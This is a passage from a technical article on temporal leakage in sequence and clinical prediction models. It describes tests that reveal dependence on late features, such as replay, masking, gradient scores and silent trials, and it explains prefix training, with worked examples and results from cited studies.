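They also trained complete networks in two stages. In the first stage, the texture's reliability differed between networks, and in the second, the texture nearly always indicated the correct answer. After a first stage in which the texture was no better than chance, accuracy on conflict images was 0.305, compared with 0.088 when the texture had matched the answer 75% of the time. One pass through the second-stage data reduced the 0.305 to 0.047, and the networks then chose the object that the texture indicated 83% of the time. After 48 passes, accuracy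 on conflict images was zero regardless of the first stage.

Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep the cue unreliable throughout training, because starting with an unreliable cue does not stop the model from relying on it later. If the same holds for sequences, a hospital that trains a model on first-day snapshots and then fine-tunes it on final ones could lose most of the benefit of the first stage. Keeping early snapshots in the training set until the end would avoid this.

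## How to find out whether a model depends on a late feature

A model that has learned nothing from early data can still score very well on final snapshots, so developers need other tests to find the fault. The easiest tests need only the data. Others need a trained model or a second round of training, and for the most demanding test, developers run the model on live records for weeks.

### Checking the data

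Developers can start by checking that every value in a snapshot existed at the prediction time. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* makes this check automatic, as part of a procedure called LEAP (Leakage-Excluded Early-Availability Protocol). For each case $i$ and each group of features $g$, the program notes the time of the latest record it used:

$$T_{i,g}^{(t)} = \max\{\tau(r) : r \text{ is used to compute group } g\}$$

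If this time is later than the cutoff $t$ for any case, the program stops.

To measure how much such errors matter, the researchers also deliberately broke their own rule. They predicted which students would pass, using 32,593 course enrolments at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. With seven days of data, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.715. Adding later records raised it to 0.967, and adding only later submissions and grades raised it to 0.962.

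The check is reliable only if the dates show when each feature became available. The Open University data include the date a student submitted an assignment but not the date the grade was released, so the researchers assumed that grades were available on the day of submission. By day 56, the average grade was the most important feature in their best model. If marking took two weeks, part of that model's AUROC of 0.860 came from grades that had not yet been released.

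Some values have no date, so a time filter on events won't catch them. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an audit of a model that predicts death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a stay. The audit found that an earlier version had used the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge. That version stored the length of stay as a fixed property of the visit, alongside age and sex. The researchers removed this feature and replaced all their earlier results.

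A date can also be misleading. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, audited a benchmark in which models predict, for example, which music genres a person will listen to. Models may use the correct answers for earlier dates. By comparing each answer with the person's recorded activity on the surrounding days, they found that in three of the four datasets, an answer described a single day about five days after the date attached to it. The benchmark gave models the answer right after the attached date, before the day it described. Checking the dates alone would not have revealed this. When they withheld each answer until the day it described was over, every method that used past answers lost between 3% and 17% of its score.

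A second data test is to build the features twice. Developers first run their usual code with the cutoff switched on, then delete every row after the cutoff from the raw data and run the same code again. If the two sets of features differ, some part of the code has used rows from after the cutoff. Developers can run this test without knowing which feature might be at fault.

Sarkar and Thakur (2026), in *OncoTraj*, added this test to a benchmark of 813 lung cancer patients after getting a suspiciously high score. Their models predicted, at the start of treatment with the drug osimertinib, whether the cancer would later progress, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94. Two features that track the share of mutated DNA used samples taken after treatment began, some close to the time of progression. After Sarkar and Thakur corrected these features, the AUROC fell to chance.

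This exposed a fault in the label. Nearly every patient's cancer progresses eventually, so the label was almost the same for everyone and no model could have done well. Changing the label to progression within 12 months, which happened to 45% of the patients, raised the AUROC to 0.716. Part of that increase was also spurious. One source, with 107 patients, gave no individual dates, so the benchmark assigned them all the same progression time of about 19 months. All of them therefore counted as free of progression at 12 months, and a model could recognise them from a feature that named the source. Without that feature, the AUROC was 0.680. Within the largest source alone, it was 0.596, with a confidence interval that included 0.5.

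Building the features twice could not have revealed either of these later problems, because the label isn't a feature and the source is known from the start. The test can also miss updated rows. A treatment row may have the date treatment began and an end date filled in a year later, and deleting later rows would not remove it. The feature list in *OncoTraj* includes time on therapy, measured to the end of treatment or the last follow-up. This feature would reveal a lot if the test missed it in this way, but the low final scores suggest that didn't happen.

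A third data test measures how well each feature predicts the outcome by itself. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software that rescales each feature's AUROC so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and flags any feature that scores 0.9 or more. In simulations with no real signal, the software always detected one kind of planted leak and never detected the other three, although one of those three contained no information in that setting. In a study of gene data, it missed a noisy copy of the outcome, which scored 0.540. A joint test of all the features detected a problem in that study, but Korkmaz found that the joint test also gives a positive result on clean data if the legitimate features are predictive.

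This scan would also miss the palliative-care order in the fictional hospital. The order's AUROC of 0.90 on final snapshots rescales to 0.79, which is below the threshold. Developers could spot it more easily by repeating the scan at several times after admission, because its AUROC is only 0.51 on the first day.

Correctly dated records, like the antibiotic orders, can still reflect what staff already expect. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that neither time filters nor lists of banned words reliably remove hints of those expectations from clinical notes, so developers also have to test the model itself.

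### Plotting performance over time

The simplest test is to plot the model's AUROC against time since the start of the sequence. Developers give the same finished model snapshots from day one, day two and so on, and score each day separately. A low score early on is suspicious but doesn't prove a fault, since early data may contain little information.

As in the six-step example, a new model trained at each time point provides a reference score for that point. The student study trained one every week, and its best AUROC rose from 0.715 on day 7 to 0.785 on day 21 and 0.860 on day 56. If a model trained only on end-of-course data scored 0.60 on day 7, the shortfall from 0.715 would be due to how it was trained.

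The same plot should show average predicted risk next to the observed frequency of the outcome. AUROC alone would not reveal a misread missing flag, because the misreading doesn't change how the cases are ranked.

Developers can also plot performance against time before the outcome. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (Lauritsen, Kalør and colleagues, 2019) does this for two neural networks, using records from Danish hospitals. One, a simple network, received totals and averages over several periods and was trained on data from three hours before sepsis began. The other processed the events in order.

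| Time before sepsis | AUROC of the simple network | AUROC of the sequence network |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.872 | 0.879 |
| 3 hours | 0.871 | 0.842 |
| 10 hours | 0.751 | 0.792 |
| 24 hours | 0.619 | 0.752 |

Anyone who tested only at three hours would have chosen the simple network, which was much worse at 24 hours. Its average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the highest-risk predictions, was 0.578 at three hours but only 0.395 at 15 minutes, when the patients were closer to sepsis and the prediction should have been easier. The peak at three hours, exactly the time used in training, suggests that the model learned what patients look like three hours before sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues also think the choice of training time explains the network's good result at three hours.

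Missing data may explain part of the decline. All the patients with sepsis had at least two vital signs recorded in the six hours before it began, but only 32% did between 30 and 24 hours before.

A difference in scores over time can be misleading. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compared language models' forecasting scores on earlier and later questions, all settled after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the answers. GPT-5.5 still showed a gap of 0.061 between the two halves. When the researchers limited all five models to the same short period, the gap shrank to 0.008, so the original gap had depended on how long a period the questions covered.

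### Leaving a gap before the outcome

Instead of plotting every distance, developers can require a minimum amount of warning. Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026), in *Actionwave*, a benchmark for predictions from bedside monitors, define the two periods involved as

$$\text{input: } [T - W,\; T) \qquad \text{outcome: } [T + G,\; T + G + H)$$

where $T$ is the prediction time, $W$ is how far back the model can look, $G$ is the gap and $H$ is the length of the period in which the outcome counts. With a gap of six hours and an outcome period of 12, a prediction at noon uses data up to noon and concerns events between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. If the score collapses as soon as there is a small gap, the model probably depends on something that appears just before the outcome.

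A longer gap, like cutting records off earlier, changes which patients are in the test. In the Michigan sepsis data, a six-hour gap would exclude more than half of the patients with sepsis. Peng and colleagues keep each patient in the same training or test group for every gap, but warn that eligibility, follow-up and the frequency of the outcome can still vary. A stricter comparison would score the model at every gap on only the patients who qualify for the longest one, but this sample would be smaller and less typical.

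### Replaying each sequence

In a replay, developers feed a stored record to the model in the order it arrived and have the model make a prediction at every scheduled time. This shows when the alarms would have gone off and how many. Nearly all the alarms may come in the last hour of the stay, or in the first hour for every patient, and a single AUROC can hide both patterns.

Lauritsen and colleagues add a rule that an alarm stays on once raised, because staff can't undo what they did in response to it. The score at any time is therefore the highest prediction so far. In one emergency department, the sequence network had flagged 39 of 236 patients with sepsis by three hours before onset, with about nine false alarms for each correct one. Of those 39, 27 had not yet received intravenous antibiotics or had a blood culture. By 24 hours before onset, the network had flagged only 17 of 149 patients,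 with about 19 false alarms for each correct one. These figures are much less impressive than an AUROC of 0.842, but they are much closer to what staff would experience.

A replay of stored data doesn't reproduce everything. For example, a laboratory result will appear too early in the replay if the database records it at the time the blood sample was taken instead of the time the result came back.

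### Masking a feature, and using it alone

Developers who suspect that a model depends on a particular feature can hide it from the finished model to measure *reliance*, or how much worse the model does without it. They can also train a new model on that feature alone to measure *sufficiency*, or how well the feature predicts the outcome by itself. The two results can be very different.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues ran both tests on claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers (*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, 2026). They predicted whether each claim would succeed, fail or end in some other way, using short summaries that language models had extracted from the written judgments. Because a judgment explains a decision already made, its wording can reveal the result.

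The main model was a linear classifier that used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model marked 200 of these phrases, including "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages the results over the three outcomes. A perfect score is 100, and always predicting a loss would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset.

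| Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

A model using only 4% of the phrases came close to the full model's score and outscored two legal specialists, who scored about 51 after reading the same summaries. But hiding those phrases from the full model lowered its score by only 1.4 points.

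Overlapping features can produce this pattern. Suppose the final snapshots in the six-step example contain two identical flags, such as a palliative-care order and a do-not-resuscitate order that doctors always enter together. Either flag alone gives the right answer 98% of the time. A logistic regression trained by gradient descent from equal starting weights splits the weight of 3.89 evenly, giving each flag 1.95. Masking one flag by setting it to 0 lowers accuracy only to 97.2%, because the other still outweighs the five early bits unless all five disagree with it. Masking both lowers accuracy to 68.3%. Testing the flags only one at a time would therefore suggest that the model hardly depends on either.

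In the tribunal data, the other 4,800 phrases may also contain much of the same information as the 200. Some of them are probably legitimate descriptions of the dispute, and some are probably leaks that the language model overlooked. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each classified a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them, while the language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. One influential phrase on the language model's list was "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a common type of wage claim and would be known to everyone involved before the hearing. So the 56.07 probably includes some legitimate information, and the 60.85 some leakage.

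Averaging over all claims also makes the effect of masking look smaller. Legal experts found language that revealed the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, and masking can have little effect on the others. With a test set this size, a difference of about one point could also be partly due to chance.

Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still find useful information once the leaks are gone. That is plausible, but the masked summaries still come from judgments written after the decision, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would do with documents from before a hearing. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when researchers switched to such documents, though those documents may also have lacked relevant facts.

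For late features, it makes sense to mask all the related features together, on early snapshots as well as final ones. Replacing a flag with "no" shows how the model will behave in use if the software treats a missing flag as a "no", while replacing it with a neutral value shows what the model has learned from the other features.

A predictive feature doesn't always become a shortcut, so showing that a feature is sufficient for prediction doesn't prove that a model depends on it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained classifiers on sounds with a misleading background and then tested them without it. The results suggested a shortcut for four pairs of sounds, including birds with wind, but not for dogs with a clock.

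### Gradients and importance scores

Masking requires a suspect. Attribution methods can help to find one, by estimating how much each part of the input affects the model. The method that Ibarra and colleagues propose uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, which measures how much a small change in that value would change the model's error. They average this gradient over all $n_c$ training examples of a class $c$ at each time point $t$, and then calculate how much of the total belongs to the single largest point:

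$$\delta_{t,c} = \left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|, \qquad \text{SAG}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}$$

The Shortcut Aggregate Gradient (SAG) method needs no test data and no clean version of the training set. A SAG score above 0.15 counts as evidence of a shortcut.

The method was tested on the 24 datasets in which a planted spike had clearly harmed the model. On the hand-movement data, the score for the class with the spike rose from 0.036 to 0.218. The method found 19 of the 24 planted shortcuts (79%) and raised no false alarms on the original data. In four datasets, however, it also flagged the class that had no spike.

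The threshold may not work as well on other data. One clean dataset scored 0.146, just under the threshold. Its series have only 24 points, so a single point can more easily account for a large share of the total. Each planted shortcut was also a spike at the first time point in every positive example. But a palliative-care order may appear on day 3 of one stay and day 20 of another, so averaging by time since admission would spread its effect over many points. Counting time back from the end of each stay might help, but three or four related late features could still share the gradient and keep the maximum low. A high score also doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate measurement that is decisive at one moment.

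Importance scores for ordinary features have a similar weakness, because different models can divide importance differently among correlated features. In the student study, the average grade had an importance of 0.62 in one model on day 56 and about 0.33 in another, although the two models had trained on the same data and had almost the same AUROC (0.860 and 0.858). A reader who saw only the second score might think the grade mattered half as much.

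In the tribunal study, phrases on the leak list were more likely than others to have very large weights, even though masking the whole list reduced performance only slightly. A weight in a linear model measures how much a phrase changes the prediction when it occurs, but not how often it occurs or whether other phrases would lead to the same answer without it. Importance scores are therefore useful for choosing which features to mask, but masking is still needed to find out whether the model depends on them.

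### Comparing cases with the same outcome

Sometimes the clue can't be masked. For example, a model may infer the date of a mammogram from the look of the image, which depends on the equipment. Xu, Dai and colleagues studied how this can distort models that predict when an event such as cancer will occur (*Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, 2026).

Suppose a study ends in August 2020. A woman who had a mammogram in 2019 can count as a cancer case if doctors find cancer by then, but she can't count as having stayed cancer-free for five years, because five years haven't passed. The only recent images with a known five-year outcome are therefore those followed by cancer, so a model that recognises recent images can appear to predict cancer.

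To test whether a model uses the date, Xu and colleagues compare pairs of records with the same outcome and a similar length of follow-up. They calculate the fraction of pairs in which the model gives the more recent record the higher risk, which they call *outcome-conditional date concordance*. It should be about 0.5 if the model doesn't use the date.

They tested it on 25,511 mammograms from 8,702 women. With follow-up to 2020, the AUROC for predicting five-year cancer was 0.96 for the date alone and 0.86 for the model, and the concordance was 0.58. They then extended the follow-up to 2025 and trained a new model on the same images. The AUROC fell to 0.55 for the date and 0.68 for the model, and the concordance fell to 0.49. The first model's AUROC was 0.18 higher than the second's, but its concordance was only 0.08 above the neutral value of 0.5, so even a small departure from 0.5 deserves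 attention.

A high concordance doesn't prove leakage, because the real risk may also change over the years. In their simulations, one type of model had a concordance of 0.88 both when the study's end date had created a false pattern and when later patients really were at higher risk. They therefore treat high concordance as a warning sign, and advise checking separately for changes in the event rate and for differences in follow-up.

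The same comparison could work with time since admission instead of the calendar date, although Xu and colleagues don't test this. If patients who never develop sepsis get higher scores when their records are shorter, the model is probably using the length of the record. The warning about real change applies here too, since newly admitted patients may be at higher risk.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but the staff treating the patients don't see its predictions. Its alerts therefore can't change anyone's treatment, so a faulty model does no harm.

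*A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that revealed a fault two earlier tests had missed. The team, at Duke University, had trained a recurrent network on 17,491 hospital visits, 464 of them with sepsis, to predict whether a child would develop sepsis within the next six hours. In the two earlier tests, its AUROC was 0.936 on held-out visits and 0.937 on 6,545 visits from the following 18 months.

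The team then ran the model every 15 minutes for two months. They expected about two alarms a day and got about 30. The model raised an alarm for almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

The cause was the length of the records. For children with sepsis, the developers had cut off the record when the child met the criteria, which shortened the average from 460 hours to 40. The other children's records averaged 77 hours. The network needed inputs of equal length, so the developers padded every record shorter than 168 hours with zeros. They then used layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and spread. After this step, records with more zeros had lower values on average, and the model learned to associate short records with sepsis, even though every record starts out short in live use.

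When Tang and colleagues retrained the model without layer normalisation, its AUROC was 0.782. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.440 to 0.01, which leaves the model with little practical value. None of the input features was suspicious and every measurement had the right date, so a time-stamp check or a list of important features would probably have found nothing.

The test on later visits missed the fault because it gave the model each complete record at once, as in training, whereas live data arrived hour by hour. Replaying the stored records would probably have exposed the problem with much less effort, as long as the developers hadn't cut off the sepsis records in advance. A silent trial is still worth running after a successful replay, because it also includes late laboratory results, missing connections and anything else that the stored data don't reproduce.

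The trial's weakness is its small number of outcomes. It covered about 1,475 visits, which would include only about 39 cases of sepsis at the earlier rate of 2.65%. That is too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, though the team could notice 30 alarms a day without a precise estimate.

| Test | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the latest record used with the cutoff | Values from after the prediction time |
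| Build the features twice | Code that uses later rows |
| Score each feature alone at several times | A feature that becomes predictive only near the end |
| Plot AUROC and average risk by time since the start | Neglect of early data, or a misread missing value |
| Plot performance by time before the outcome, or leave a gap | A model that works only close to the outcome |
| Replay each sequence | Alarms that come too late, too often or on arrival |
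| Train on the suspected features alone | Features that nearly give away the outcome |
| Mask the suspected features together | Reliance on those features |
| Calculate the gradient score | Dependence on one fixed time point |
| Compare dates among cases with the same outcome | Predictions that follow the date of the record |
| Run a silent trial | Differences between stored and live data |

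## Training on every prefix of the sequence

When tests show that a model neglects early data, its developers can often fix the problem with *prefix training*, in which one model learns from prefixes of many lengths, each labelled with the outcome of the whole case. A hospital stay that ended in death on Saturday provides separate examples for Monday, Tuesday and every later day, all with the label 1. Most of these examples don't contain the late feature, so the model has to use other information to fit them.

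### The new objective

Training on final snapshots minimises the average loss at the end of each sequence:

$$L_{\text{end}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_\theta(x^{(T)}),\, y\right)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and $\ell$ is a loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Prefix training replaces the end time $T$ with a time $t$ drawn from a distribution $q$:

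$$L_{\text{prefix}}(\theta) = \sum_t q(t)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\, y\right) \mid T \geq t\right]$$

For each $t$, the average covers only the cases still in progress at that time. If $q(t)$ is the share of predictions that users will request at time $t$, the weighted loss is the average loss on the distribution of cases the model will receive in use. A hospital that wants a single forecast 24 hours after admission should put all of $q$ at 24 hours. If it wants a forecast every 12 hours, it should weight each of those times in proportion to the number of patients still in the hospital.

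In theory, the exact choice of $q$ hardly matters. The best prediction at time $t$ is $\Pr(y=1 \mid x^{(t)},\, T \geq t)$, and a flexible enough model that has access to $t$ can learn this separately for every time with a positive $q(t)$, given enough data. Improving accuracy on day one then does not reduce it on day six. In practice, data and capacity are limited, and some models cannot determine $t$, so putting more weight on one part of the sequence can lower accuracy elsewhere.

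### Four ways to train on prefixes

Much of this work comes from early time-series classification, which aims to label a sequence correctly before it is complete. *Approaches and Applications of Early Classification of Time Series* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes an older approach, in which developers train a separate classifier for every prefix length and look for the shortest length at which the predictions are stable enough. A series of 150 points would need 150 classifiers, while prefix training needs only one.

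The simplest method is to list all the prefixes. Developers cut each sequence at every scheduled time, compute the features from the records up to the cut, and add the result to the training set as a separate row. This works with any algorithm, including decision trees, but it produces a lot of data. A network that processes each prefix from the beginning takes 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 steps for a single sequence of length 60.

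Random truncation is cheaper. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Earliness-Aware Deep Convolutional Networks for Early Time Series Classification*, trained an image-style network on time series as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training series.
2. For each series, draw a cut point $s$ from the geometric distribution $P(s) = \rho^{\,s-1}(1-\rho)$.
3. Delete everything after point $s$ and keep the label.
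4. Update the network on the shortened series, then return to the first step.

Training draws a new cut point each time it uses a series, so the network gradually learns from many prefixes of that series. Under a geometric distribution, the chance of a cut is the same at every point the series reaches, so short prefixes are the most common. For example, with $\rho = 0.98$ and a series of 150 points, the average prefix has just under 50 points, and about 5% of draws leave the series whole.

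A third method, *per-step loss*, suits networks that process a sequence in order. The output of a recurrent network at step $t$ depends only on the inputs up to $t$, so one pass through the sequence gives a prediction for every prefix. Lipton and colleagues used this in *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) under the name *target replication*, because it copies the label to every step. Their loss combines the average over all steps with the loss at the last one:

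$$L = \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\hat{y}_t,\, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\hat{y}_T,\, y)$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. They wanted to make complete sequences easier to classify, and early prediction was not the goal. With this loss and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), their networks did better on raw measurements than the best competing model did on features designed by hand. Lipton and colleagues also mention similar work on video and text, in which the weight of each step rose linearly towards the end.

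Per-step loss is safe only if the prediction at each step cannot use later inputs. In a network that processes the sequence in both directions, the prediction at step 3 could depend on a flag from step 6. A transformer needs a causal mask, which blocks access to later positions.

The fourth method gives later prefixes more weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Semantic Sensing for Resource-Adaptive AI-RAN*, recognise hand gestures from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals. Their loss for a sequence of length $T$ is

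$$L = \omega\,\ell_T + (1-\omega)\,\frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{P}} w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{P}} w_t}, \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $\omega$ is the share of the loss assigned to the complete sequence. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every fourth step before the end, except those in the first 20% of the sequence, which may contain too little information to recognise the gesture. They set $\kappa$ to 2. They set $\omega$ to 0.7 in the first stage of training and 0.5 in the second.

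These settings strongly favour the end of the sequence. If $\mathcal{P}$ contained only the prefixes at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the 20% prefix would receive 1.7% of the total loss in the second stage, and the complete sequence would receive 50%. That is reasonable if most predictions will be made late in the sequence, but a hospital that cares most about the first day would want nearly the opposite.

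Developers can also change the prefix lengths during training. In *Incremental sequence learning*, de Jong (2016) started with the first few steps of each sequence and lengthened the prefixes whenever the network's error fell below a threshold. The network reached ordinary training's best result 20 times faster, and its final test error was 74% lower. But its task was to predict the next pen movement in a handwritten digit, so it still had to make predictions early in each sequence when training moved on to complete sequences. An outcome model with a loss only at the end would finish training on final snapshots alone. The texture experiments by Park and colleagues suggest it could then quickly come to rely on the late feature.

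### The six-step example, repaired

The six-step example has five weak bits and a strong flag at step 6. The model trained on final snapshots was 98% accurate at step 6 but only 50% accurate at step 5, because it misread the missing flag.

Now suppose the training set contains all six snapshots of every case. A missing flag still looks like a negative one, so a positive case has a flag value of −1 at the first five steps and, 2% of the time, at the sixth. That makes 5.02 of its six snapshots on average, compared with 5.98 for a negative case. If a model adds up one log-ratio per feature and doesn't know the step, the value −1 now contributes

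$$\log\frac{5.02}{5.98} = -0.175$$

instead of −3.89. A positive flag occurs only at step 6 and still contributes 3.89.

At step 5, even a three-to-two majority of the bits contributes 0.405, which outweighs −0.175. The model therefore follows the majority and is right 68.3% of the time, the best possible with five bits. Its average predicted risk rises from about 3% to about 46%, close to the true 50%.

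This lowers the model's overall accuracy at step 6 from 98% to 83.1%. Half of the cases at that step have a negative flag, which the model can't distinguish from a missing one. It has to rely on the bits instead, and gets only 68.3% of these cases right. Developers can avoid this loss by coding a missing flag differently from a negative one, or by giving the model the step number and letting the flag's weight depend on it.

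| Training snapshots | Can the model tell a missing flag from a negative one? | Accuracy at step 5 | Accuracy at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 only | No | 50% | 98% |
| All six steps | No | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| All six steps | Yes | 68.3% | 98% |

The model in the second row depends heavily on the choice of $q$. If 90% of the weight were on step 6 and the rest were spread evenly over the other steps, a flag value of −1 would contribute −2.12. The five bits contribute at most 2.03, so the model would again classify every case as negative at step 5.

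Recoding the flag would have fixed this version of the example without any new snapshots, but it doesn't help when the flag screens off the bits. Prefix training still helps then, because no case has a flag at step 5 and only the bits can reduce the loss there. With prefix training, a model that recognises a missing flag reaches 68.2% at step 5 and stays at 98% at step 6.

Prefix training also counters slow learning. Once a model trained on final snapshots has fitted the flag, the gradient on each bit is about 0.008. If the model trains on all six snapshots and the input clearly marks when the flag is missing, the gradient is about 0.085 for the first bit, which is present at every step, and 0.018 for the fifth, which is present at only two.

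### Measured gains and losses

The most direct comparison comes from videos of people trying to catch a ball. Lang, Giese and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,975 attempts by 34 people, some with movement disorders or autism, in *Early Recognition of Ball Catching Success in Clinical Trials with RNN-Based Predictive Classification*. They trained recurrent networks to predict from the last 60 frames (600 milliseconds) of an attempt whether the person would catch the ball. One network had a loss only at the end of the sequence, and another had a loss at every frame.

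The end-only network was 81.3% accurate with all 60 frames, but fell below chance when it had only the first 34 to 47. In the one attempt that Lang and colleagues show in detail, the ball first touched the hand at frame 40, so the network did worst around when an early prediction would have been useful. The network with a per-step loss stayed above chance throughout, but was only 67.1% accurate with all 60 frames.

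A drop of 14 points is much larger than the theory above predicts. An equal average over 60 frames gives the last frame only 1/60 of the weight, and most frames come before the catch. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a mixed loss like the one Lipton and colleagues used would give the last frame about half the weight, but Lang and colleagues didn't try one. The two networks also had slightly different training settings. The architecture probably explains some of the drop too, since convolutional networks that made a prediction at every frame generally did better than the recurrent network with the per-step loss.

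Random truncation reduced accuracy on complete series much less in the experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues. They trained the same network on full series and on randomly cut ones from 12 public datasets. The network trained on cut series was more accurate on incomplete series, especially when only 20–40% of a series was available. On complete series, its error was higher on 11 datasets and equal on the other, but the average difference was only 1.2 percentage points. Part of that difference may have the same cause as the fall to 83.1% in the six-step example. The network keeps only the strongest response to each pattern, wherever it occurs, so it has no direct information about whether a missing pattern could still appear.

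They also varied $\rho$. On two datasets, a larger $\rho$, which gives longer prefixes, raised accuracy on complete series but lowered it sharply on short prefixes. On a third, a larger $\rho$ improved accuracy at every length, and on a fourth, it made almost no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend choosing $\rho$ separately for each dataset by cross-validation. The cross-validation score should cover the points in the series at which people will use the model, since a score on complete series would favour long prefixes.

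Some early classifiers also learn when to stop waiting for data. *A Policy for Early Sequence Classification* (Cao, Utke and Klabjan, 2023) combined a loss at every step with a stopping rule that the model learned from its own accuracy at each step. Averaged over experiments with film reviews, heart recordings and share prices, the area under its curve of accuracy against waiting time was 11.8% larger than for earlier methods. On the film reviews, the gain was 17.7% over a reinforcement-learning method that learns nothing from the data after its stopping point, but only 2.4% over a method that can learn from the later data. Most of the gain on that task therefore seems to come from using the whole sequence in training. None of these comparisons included a model trained with a loss only at the final step.

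*HGCN(O)* (2025) predicts outcomes from the event logs of loan applications, using a network that represents each log as a graph. It trains and tests a separate model on the prefixes at each level of completion. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 71% with the first 30% of events to about 84% with 70%. On the other, it rose from about 46% with 30% of events to 72% with half and 76% with 70%. A model trained only on complete applications would be unlikely to do well at 30% on the second dataset, since even a model trained for that level did poorly. These levels can't be used in practice, because nobody knows that an application is 30% complete until it has finished.

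In the gesture study, the weighted-prefix model's macro-F1 was 39.7% after about a quarter of the gesture, 78.1% after 64% and 90.7% at the end. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a version trained only on complete gestures, so it is unclear how much the prefix loss contributed. The model's low score after a quarter of the gesture could reflect a lack of information or the small weight on early prefixes.

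Placido and colleagues (2023) applied prefix training to whole medical histories in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer from disease trajectories*. They used diagnosis codes from 6 million patients in Denmark, about 24,000 of whom developed pancreatic cancer. The model learned from partial histories, each ending at a different time, and predicted whether cancer would occur within a given period. This matches clinical use, where a patient's history is always incomplete.

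For cancer within three years, the best model's AUROC was 0.88. Excluding codes from the last three months before a cancer diagnosis lowered it to 0.83. Those months are likely to include the symptoms and tests that led to the diagnosis, so 0.83 is a better guide to how well the model can give an early warning. The drop measures the value of the excluded codes but doesn't show how much prefix training contributed. On records from American veterans, the Danish model's AUROC was only 0.71. A model trained on the American records reached 0.78, or 0.76 without the last three months of codes.

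### One model or several

Developers can train a separate model for each prediction time instead of one model for all times. Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning*, compared the two approaches on 28,610 intensive-care patients from Boston. The task was to predict whether a patient would develop sepsis within 30 hours of admission. Each input covered six hours of data, and the window moved forward one hour at a time, so the model predicted between 25 hours and one hour ahead. The model learns from many points in each stay, although its inputs are not full prefixes because they drop older data.

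The single model had an overall F1 score of 0.80. Models trained for one distance scored slightly higher on average, by 0.020 at 25 hours, 0.017 at 15 hours and 0.020 at five hours. Düsing and Cimiano describe most of these differences as statistically insignificant because they are within one standard deviation. But the models trained for one distance did better in 18 of the 21 comparisons in individual intensive-care units. Although these comparisons overlap, since each unit's patients appear at all three distances, the pattern suggests that using a single model does slightly reduce performance.

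The single model converged after an average of 5.3 rounds of training, compared with about 15.4 for the specialists. In each round, the units trained on their own data and a central server combined the results, so extra rounds also required more communication. A hospital using specialists would also have to test and maintain several models, and decide what to do at hours between the ones they were trained for.

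In the study with random truncation, a single network did clearly better than specialist networks, each trained for one length, on one of the four datasets tested, about the same on another, and slightly worse on a third. A specialist learns from only one prefix per case, while a single model can use what it learns at one length to improve its predictions at others. Specialists have the advantage when different lengths require very different rules and there is enough data to learn each of them.

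### Predictions that jump from step to step

A model that makes a new prediction after every event can change its answer repeatedly. Suppose the predicted risk for one patient is 50%, 90%, 50% and 90% on four successive days. Even if the average accuracy is good, staff won't know whether to act. Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring*, measure this with

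$$d_i = \frac{\left|\hat{y}_{i,2} - \hat{y}_{i,1}\right| + \dots + \left|\hat{y}_{i,T_i} - \hat{y}_{i,T_i-1}\right|}{T_i - 1}, \qquad \text{TS} = 1 - \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_n}{n}$$

where $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ is the prediction for case $i$ after event $t$, $T_i$ is the number of events in that case, $d_i$ is the average change from one prediction to the next, and $n$ is the number of cases. The patient above has a *temporal stability* of 0.60. If the predictions had been 50%, 50%, 90% and 90%, it would be 0.87.

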